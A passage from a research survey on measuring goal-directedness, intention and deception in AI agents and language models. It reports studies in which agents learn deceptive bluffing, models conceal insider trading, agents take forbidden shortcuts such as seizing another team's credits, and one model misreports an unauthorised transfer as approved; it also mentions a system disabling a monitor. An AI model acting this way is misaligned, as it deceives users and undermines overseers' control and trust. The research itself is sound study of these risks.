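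2. **Separate ends from means.** The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter arranges for it to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, and then changes the ice again. The policy no longer responds, so position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The cheese itself has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut off and the response to it remains.
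3. **Check that consequences drive the response.** The experimenter now makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the policy still responded to the location of the cheese, something other than the effects of choosing would have to explain it. The mouse's policy stops responding. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms "terminal" if it survives step 2 and disappears in step 3.
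4. **Label the nodes.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Here D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance node. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
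- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent chooses optimally, given what the others do.
- An agent with several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows entering them.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

They regard the first assumption as the most restrictive. It fails when a person and a robot share a single utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the procedure wrongly merges the two into one agent. But for checking a trained AI system, the assumption of optimal choice looks harder to satisfy. A system that learns slowly or only partly understands what has changed may not adapt even though it pursues the outcome, and the experimenter would miss its goal. The last assumption is realistic in a simulator but rarely elsewhere.

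Researchers can use the procedure to correct a diagram even if they only carry it out as a thought experiment. Kenton and colleagues show that the news recommender may still adapt to its influence on opinions when it is rewarded for predicted clicks. If developers trained the click model on past readers' clicks, a change in how posts affect opinions would change the model's predictions, and so change the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its influence on readers, although the influence diagram has no path from influenced opinions to reward. They conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism apart from the agents' policies depends on another mechanism.

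The procedure also clarifies the actor-critic case, which was a problem for the single-agent test. It identifies two agents: a critic whose policy responds to how actions change the world, and an actor whose policy responds to the critic's scores. If a modeller leaves out these details and treats the pair as one decision-maker, it has a control incentive on the state of the world and on the reward, as expected. The labels therefore depend on which variables the modeller includes.

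### Which system is adapting?

A thermostat fails the adaptation test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most reinforcement learning systems. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy doesn't adapt.

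They present this as an insight about where simple agents get their goals, but it is also a serious limitation for anyone who wants to check a finished network. In the coin game, an experimenter could retrain the agent with the coin in varying places. The retrained agent would presumably learn to fetch the coin, and the procedure would label the coin as the utility. But the original network would still run past the coin to the far end of the level. The experiment would have identified what training optimises, which the designers already knew.

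Language models are an intermediate case. Their weights are usually fixed after training, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that people can teach them some things in the prompt. An experimenter can therefore, without retraining a model, tell it that its actions now have different consequences and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may be indifferent to the outcome, or it may not have believed or understood the prompt.

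### A score for goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* gives all-or-nothing labels, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a continuous score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score, which is based on Dennett's intentional stance, measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a utility function U than by assuming that it acts at random.

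To make such predictions, the observer needs a model of an agent that pursues U with any degree of skill, since otherwise only perfect agents would count. For each level of expected utility that the agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These are the maximum entropy policies. For a single decision d in a situation s, they have the form

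π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_{d′} exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where β stands for how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal play. The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The sum is over the agent's decisions D, Pa_D is what the agent observes before each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of available options. The same formula holds for Markov decision processes, the standard model of tasks with many steps, except that the exponent must also account for future steps.

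Suppose that a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the β that predicts the mouse best. The model moves towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69.
2. Find the average log-probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves: 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
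3. Subtract the figure for random guessing, log ½ = −0.69. The score is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. We can read the score as the average amount of evidence that one choice provides against random behaviour. After twenty choices by the first mouse, the evidence would typically favour the cheese-seeking model by about 47 to 1. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

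Multiplying U by a constant or adding a constant to it provably doesn't change the goal-directedness score, and the score is provably zero for any outcome the system can't influence. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a higher score on a larger task doesn't by itself mean the agent is more goal-directed.

### When nobody knows the utility function

If someone suspects that a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. This is easy for the mouse because scale doesn't matter, which leaves only three utility functions over getting the cheese: wanting it, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. For larger problems, they represent the utility function as a small neural network and adjust it, together with β,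 until it predicts the behaviour as well as possible. The search can miss the best fit, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score.

This kind of search can return a trivial answer, because any system perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else. MacDermott and colleagues guard against this by allowing only utility functions over variables such as the squares an agent visits, and not over the system's own actions. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. They also expect little insight from scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, because writing that text is the model's own action.

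They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping on the cliff between them. A wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. In one experiment, the agent played optimally except for a fixed share of random moves. In the other, it always played optimally, but they made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

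| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The scores fall as behaviour becomes more random, as they should. The middle column probably drops sharply at only 10% random moves because the method models imperfect agents as maximum entropy agents, which make most of their mistakes where they do little harm. This agent was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. In the top row, the search found a utility function that does slightly worse than the true reward, which shows that the lower bound can be loose.

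The result for the larger goal is more relevant to identifying which goal a system has. The agent was optimal for a reward that valued all four goal squares equally, but it always headed for the nearest ones. A utility function that values only those squares predicts its behaviour better than one that values all four, because fewer policies do well on it. An observer who chose the utility function that fit best would therefore attribute a narrower goal to the agent than the one it was optimising. Moving the nearest squares out of reach would show whether the agent would go to the others instead.

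MEG can't make that distinction by itself, because it uses only behaviour under the conditions the observer recorded. The rock in the pipe would get the maximum score if an observer treated its size as a decision and no other size blocked the water. The coin and the far end of the level would get equal scores as long as they were in the same place. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest calculating MEG under interventions as well. They also prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. This helps with detection, since an agent with a goal for next week must also show goal-directedness towards whatever it has to affect tomorrow to reach it. But it also means that the score doesn't separate means from ends, whereas step 2 of *Discovering Agents* does. MEG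 can, however, be used on agents that pursue their goals imperfectly, while *Discovering Agents* assumes there are none.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't making full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best result that its own abilities would allow:

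GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

R is the score on the task, π is the model's actual policy, π₀ is a random policy, and π* is the best policy for an agent with the same abilities. In an invented example, a random choice of two blocks gives a tower of 15 cm on average, the model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm, and it actually builds one of 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

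All the tasks involve three, four or five simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In Information Gathering, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues tested how well the model can measure by giving it a separate task, in which it only had to estimate one block's height, and recording its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of the same size on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest.

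Three other tasks work in a similar way. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, although 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts it. The Combined Task is the same, except that the model isn't told the heights and has to measure the blocks as well.

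The researchers ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. No model was clearly using its full abilities in Information Gathering or the Combined Task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall could be due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first stage of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

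Long prompts can also make models perform worse. To check for this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models usually did better than on the full task, so the length of the conversation can't be the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in Information Gathering, but not to the level that its measuring ability allowed. The models ranked roughly the same across all four tasks, and their ranking was similar, with some exceptions, in a test of how often a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This consistency is the best evidence that the score reflects a general property of a model, although every task took place in the same toy world.

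The score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or to finish quickly, and either goal would compete with careful measurement. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues nothing very hard or that it pursues something else, which are very different findings for alignment. The study also left out reasoning models, because they often made up the environment's replies, so its results are a poor guide to the models that have since replaced the eight it tested.

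### Measurements from 2026

Studies of newer models have measured related properties rather than repeating this design. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on navigating grids. One of their experiments closely resembles step 2 of *Discovering Agents*. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs, which suggests that it had fetched the key mainly to open the door. But the useless key still had some influence, since 75% of the model's moves off the best route went towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

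The researchers also tried to distinguish a lack of goal-directedness from mistaken beliefs. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activations. Among the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the real grid still predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did (about 87% against 82.5%), which weakens this evidence. The researchers attribute the difference to reducing an imprecise representation to a single best guess. They could change the model's moves by overwriting activations only if they did so in all layers at once.

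*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests whether models keep to a goal under pressure. In a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, most of the recent models kept to this goal despite messages pushing them away from it. But many abandoned it when they continued from a record of decisions by a weaker model that had already drifted from it. A model that looks steady when tested alone may therefore be less steady when it continues another model's work.

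*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) counts how often models mentioned the winning condition in their written plans while playing the board game Risk. Gemini did so in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1%, Kimi in 1.4% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Across all models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the winning condition and 4.1 on turns when they didn't. These mentions are weak evidence of pursuing a goal, because a player can try to win without writing about it. Since Gemini wrote most of the plans that mentioned winning, the difference in territory may also reflect how well Gemini plays.

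A system may also have no single goal to find. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is mistakes it makes consistently, and variance, which is mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would appear as bias. In a synthetic task, variance made up a growing share of the error as models became larger. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a causal version of this check, which is to test what each of a system's decisions adapts to, identify the goal behind it, and compare the goals across decisions.

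### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern special cases of MEG. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that is looking for cheese gets the same score as one that is wandering about. The same happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases are less damaging than they appear, because MacDermott and colleagues present their score as a measure of evidence, and a maze in which every choice has the same result provides none. An experimenter can get evidence by using a maze in which the mouse's choices affect whether it reaches cheese.

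The problem of granularity is more serious. Suppose a mouse reliably finds the cheese. It might want that piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later, or it might just want protein. Whatever goal we describe, we can add another condition and ask whether the mouse wants that too. Experiments can settle such questions one at a time, for example by swapping the cheese for another kind, but never all of them. Goal misgeneralisation is an example of this problem, because "reach the coin" and "reach the far end" described the same successful behaviour until someone moved the coin.

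Rajcic and Søgaard also object that causal influence diagrams usually describe one agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *Discovering Agents* allows for several agents but assumes that they all play optimally against one another. People who interact with an AI system don't play optimally, so the objection still applies to most real uses.

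Measures based on a system's internals face different difficulties. Two networks can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the network, as when a mouse searches for something yellow that is in fact cheese. To show how hard it is to read a goal from a network, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But the weights determine everything such a network does, so they must contain this information in some form. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. The experiment is therefore evidence against reading goals directly from weights, but much weaker evidence against methods that observe or alter a network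 while it runs.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most general argument starts from Dennett's view, on which MEG rests, that a goal is only a useful way of describing a system. Several descriptions can then be equally good, each in its own context, and a score reflects how well a model fits the system. Rajcic and Søgaard think that researchers who treat the score as a property of the system itself have abandoned Dennett's view without noticing. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about people overriding AI systems, replies briefly that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals.

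Once researchers have fixed the candidate goals, the variables and the interventions, which candidate best predicts the system's behaviour is a matter of fact that another laboratory can check. If two descriptions of the goal agree about every situation the system will ever face, choosing between them makes no practical difference. If they disagree about some situation, an experimenter who can create it can find out which is right. Such experiments can't identify goals that nobody thought to include, or test situations that nobody can safely create. There are also proofs that behaviour can leave a goal undetermined even under generous assumptions.

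Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many interacting agents, without attributing goals to any of them. They admit that such simulations would go out of date as people found new uses for AI. A simulation also shows only what a system does under the programmed conditions. To learn whether the system would persist if those conditions changed, researchers would have to change them and rerun the simulation, which is the adaptation test on a larger scale.

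## How can an intended effect be told apart from a side effect?

A recommender that polarises its readers may have polarisation as its goal, or it may polarise them because polarised readers click more. Polarisation may also be a by-product, if the posts that attract the most clicks happen to polarise people. The readers end up equally polarised in all three cases, but only a recommender with polarisation as its goal or as a means to its goal would have reason to counteract moderators who calm readers down. The difference can also matter for liability. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that it is reasonable to hold manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is negligent or accidental.

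An instrumental control incentive can't separate intended effects from side effects, because it shows only that an effect matters to the agent's utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead defines intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing as it did.

### Would the agent have acted otherwise?

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed, some other action would be just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow without her, so she intends their growth.

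One of Ward and colleagues' examples separates an end, a means and a foreseen side effect. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bob values the payment at 50 and the garage at 20, and that we subtract 5 for his regret about the car and 1 for the effort of lighting the fire. Lighting the fire then brings him 50 − 20 − 5 − 1 = 24.

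| What would happen even if Bob lit no fire | What Bob would get without lighting it | At least 24? |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | 0 | No |
| The insurer pays | 50 | Yes |
| The garage burns down, with all that follows | 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 | Yes |
| Alice's car burns | −5 | No |

Bob therefore intends the payment and the burning of the garage, but not the loss of the car. We can separate the end from the means by asking what he would do if insurers never paid for fires. A fire would then bring him −26, so he would leave the garage alone, which shows that burning it was only a means to the payment.

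Some legal definitions of intent also include side effects that the agent knew were almost certain, which is called indirect intent. Ward and colleagues' definition leaves these out, so an agent can knowingly do great harm without intending it in their sense.

The full definition is longer because it handles two complications, the first of which is that an agent can have several reasons for one action. In an example from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), Louis gains 50 if Rufus dies and 50 if Sibella dies, so he plants a bomb to kill both. If either were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so checking one death at a time would suggest that he intended neither. The definition therefore allows us to guarantee several outcomes together, as long as we use the smallest set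 that makes another action just as good.

The other complication is that an outcome can happen by chance. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If one submarine misses the signal and wanders into the minefield at random, the spy did not intend that. So we guarantee an outcome only for the particular values of the background noise where doing so is needed.

In symbols, let π be the policy that the agent followed and O the variables whose outcomes are in question. The agent intentionally causes those outcomes in setting *e* if there are an alternative policy π̂, a set of variables Y that includes O, and a collection W of settings for each variable in Y (with *e* among those for O) such that

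E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_{π|W}}]

and no smaller Y or W would do. On the right, the agent follows π̂, but in the settings W the variables in Y take the values that π would have given them. All of this is calculated in the agent's own model of the world, because an agent can intend only what it has some idea of causing.

### Intention and control incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as a control incentive: a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The two can still differ once the model's numbers are specified. In the earlier recommender example, the polarising post earned 0.4 clicks now and 0.8 later, and the neutral post earned 0.5 and 0.5. If readers were going to become polarised whatever they saw, the neutral post would earn 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, more than the polarising post's 1.2. The recommender would then choose the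 neutral post, so in choosing the polarising one it intends to polarise readers.

In another version, the polarising post earns 0.9 now but annoys readers so much that later clicks fall to 0.3, for a total of 1.2. If readers were going to be annoyed anyway, the neutral post would earn only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the recommender would still choose the polarising one. It again has a control incentive on opinions, but it doesn't intend to change them.

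The case is harder to judge when the polarising post earns 0.7 now and 0.8 later. The recommender would choose that post even if it had no effect on opinions. But if both the immediate clicks and the change in opinions were guaranteed, the neutral post would be just as good, at 1.5. Guaranteeing only one of them would not be enough. So under the definition, the recommender intends the polarisation, just as Louis intends both deaths. I expect many people would instead call the polarisation a welcome bonus.

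### An earlier definition and two hard cases

Ward and colleagues built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which has two steps. The first finds the variables an agent intends to affect, by looking for the smallest set that would make another action just as good. The second picks, from the values the agent thinks possible for those variables, the one that is best for the agent. If a patient dies in a risky operation, the definition correctly implies that the surgeon intended the patient to survive, because the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived and survival was the better outcome.

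The second step fails when the best outcome is outside the agent's control. Ward and colleagues imagine a viewer who sometimes falls asleep with a video app running, which is the best possible outcome for the app's recommender. The recommender can't make the viewer fall asleep, yet under the earlier definition it intends to gain viewing time only from the sleeping viewer, not from the waking viewer for whom it chose the video. Under the newer definition, it intends to gain viewing time only from the waking viewer. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model.

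Both definitions have trouble with a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. Under both definitions, the person who pulls the lever intends the man's death if the model uses one variable for the collision and the death, but not if it uses separate variables, because the death alone wouldn't stop the trolley. The definitions agree because they use the same rule about smallest sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, and think a single variable is appropriate when the agent can't imagine the collision without the death. An auditor would meet this problem with a system that shuts down a monitoring program to free up memory. Whether the system intends to escape oversight could depend on whether the auditor's model has separate variables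 for stopping the program and losing oversight.

The rule can also fail to count a goal as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades at 10 and the job that they lead to at another 10, while studying costs 1. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, and the student would have no reason to study. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, so the student counts as not intending to get the job. Adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment solves the problem, but a modeller has to notice that something is missing. An auditor applying the rule to an AI system could similarly overlook one thing the system values because it always follows from another.

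### Testing language models

Nobody can read an agent's utility function or world model directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. In this version, an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

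The agent in the coin game carried on to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, changing the prompt to guarantee an outcome:

| Situation | GPT-4's first response | Change to the prompt | New response | Result of the test |
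|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user may be having a heart attack and asks about aspirin | Call for emergency help | An ambulance is already coming | Chew an aspirin | GPT-4 intended the user to get help |
| GPT-4 has to make a user say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user mentions a banana | Stops hinting | GPT-4 intended the user to say it |
| The same task | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user mentions an apple | Keeps hinting | GPT-4 did not intend the user to say "apple" |

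When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on. These single conversations show that the test gives sensible results in easy cases, but they don't show how often GPT-4 has a given intention.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into multiple-choice benchmarks, with questions written by GPT-4. A model showed helpful intent if it chose a helpful answer, such as suggesting a painkiller, and switched to another helpful answer when told that the user had already taken one. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored nearly perfectly. The smallest models scored lowest. The researchers attribute this to weaker reasoning, so the score partly measures ability.

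A second benchmark tested whether models intended to use unethical means. In one question, a user wants a better job, their superior holds the only suitable one, and the model can suggest spreading rumours. A model counted as intending the unethical means if it suggested the rumours when the goal required them and gave harmless advice when it didn't. No model did this consistently. Two of the Llama chat models usually chose the unethical answer in both situations, which doesn't count as intention under this test but is hardly safer.

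### Deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Everitt and colleagues use intention to define deception. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The definition of belief is also behavioural. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The third condition requires only that S lacks the belief, so S can also deceive by bluffing when it has no view on the matter.

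*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T's best policy is to attack only when S retreats.

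S averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 if it always defends, and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 if it honestly retreats when weak. But if T were certain not to attack, honesty would average 3 and be the better choice, so S intends to stop T from attacking. When a weak S defends, T acts as if it had seen that S was strong, but T would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong, S doesn't share that belief, and S has deceived T.

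An agent trained to play S without a safeguard learned this deceptive policy. Sahbane and colleagues then added a program that, during training, checked each policy that improved on the current one against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones. With this check, the agent learned the best honest policy in this game and in a second one, where S sends T a hint about a hidden number. The program had to check every possible setting and needed a safe policy to start from. Both requirements are easy to meet in games this small but may be impractical elsewhere.

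It is harder to show that a language model's false statement serves any purpose. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program trades and hides it a quarter of the time, but nothing in the program selects the lie for its effect on anyone.

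To look for such a selection, Shkolnikov had two open-weight models play a trader who had received an inside tip, and asked them whether they had received non-public information. In some runs the trader's manager already knew about the tip, so a denial couldn't mislead her. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. This is causal evidence that the chance to mislead someone affects what these models prefer to say. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

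The purpose of the concealment is also unclear. Telling the models that the trader's objective was to maximise returns made them conceal more, even when concealment would forfeit the gains, although Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory. The experiments could not show whether the deceptive strategy came from the prompt, from training data or from an objective of the model's own.

### Does usefulness drive rule-breaking?

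*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tests whether models take shortcuts because the shortcuts are useful. Its benchmark has seven tasks in simulated computer workspaces, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Automatic checks of the workspace record whether the agent took the shortcut.

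Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight variants, for 1,680 runs. They were GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6. Across all variants, they took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
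| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Comparing the two permitted shortcuts isolates the effect of usefulness. Models took the useful one in 8.1% of runs and the useless one in 0.5%. Since the rules were the same in both variants, usefulness seems to have affected the choice. But using a permitted shortcut isn't misconduct, and no variant had a shortcut that was both forbidden and useless. The best evidence about forbidden shortcuts is that their use rose from 4 runs to 37 when the official route was blocked. Raising the stakes made no difference to how often models used them.

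The run records also suggest that the agents took the shortcuts to finish the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review all 86 cases. One of the reviewers, Kimi K2.6, was also among the models tested. The review confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83 cases. Of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first in 74 and linked the shortcut to the task in its messages in 78. When the official route in the credits task was blocked, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. In the same task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

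The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of this behaviour, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when reporting the obstacle counted as completing the task, as expected if the shortcut was only a means to completing it. However, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts by the same amount, so the new way to complete the task may not have caused the drop.

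Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't conclude that this was deliberate deception. Their benchmark couldn't show intent to deceive, because it never varied what the reader of the report already knew.

### When the system's beliefs are unknown

All these tests assume that the system understands the situation as the experimenter does. In a case philosophers have long discussed, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

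Ward and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4. They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. But the teaching would be unintentional if GPT-4 hadn't connected the French text with explosives until the user named them. It's also possible that GPT-4 had understood the text all along and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the teaching might be intentional. GPT-4's responses would be the same in either case.

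Unknown beliefs also make negative results hard to interpret. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how 12 features of a situation affect unsanctioned behaviour, using 23 models, 11 simulated environments and more than 600,000 samples. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its apparent purpose had only a small effect. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive such behaviour. This seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, but they say they don't know whether the models believed the action would work. They also conveyed whether it would work more subtly than they conveyed threats or conflicts of goals, which often took up several paragraphs. A model that missed the hint would behave the same way whether or not the action would work, even if it cared only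 about results.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses models' own outputs to measure how important a goal is to them and how severe they consider a harm. An experimenter could similarly ask a model, after each run, whether its action would have worked. But the answer might not reflect what the model represented when it acted. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only that they had done so. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers varied across all ten even though every run had been identical up to that question, so they had not made a particular choice beforehand.

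## Does a capable agent have to contain a causal model of its world?

If a system's reports about its beliefs are unreliable, an examiner might still infer those beliefs from what the system can do. A doctor who makes good decisions in many different wards must know something about how drugs affect diseases. If this kind of competence always requires a model of causes and effects, an examiner could recover the model from the system's choices and use it to predict which plans the system expects to work.

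It isn't obvious that a capable agent needs a model of its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model (recounted in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that a model is necessary, but a "model" in that theorem can be as trivial as a rule that always takes the same action.

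### The 2024 theorem

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes. They represent the task as a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable without taking any other variable into account, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. An examiner can also mix two interventions, making one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. The agent learns which change σ has occurred and responds with a policy π_σ, which must satisfy

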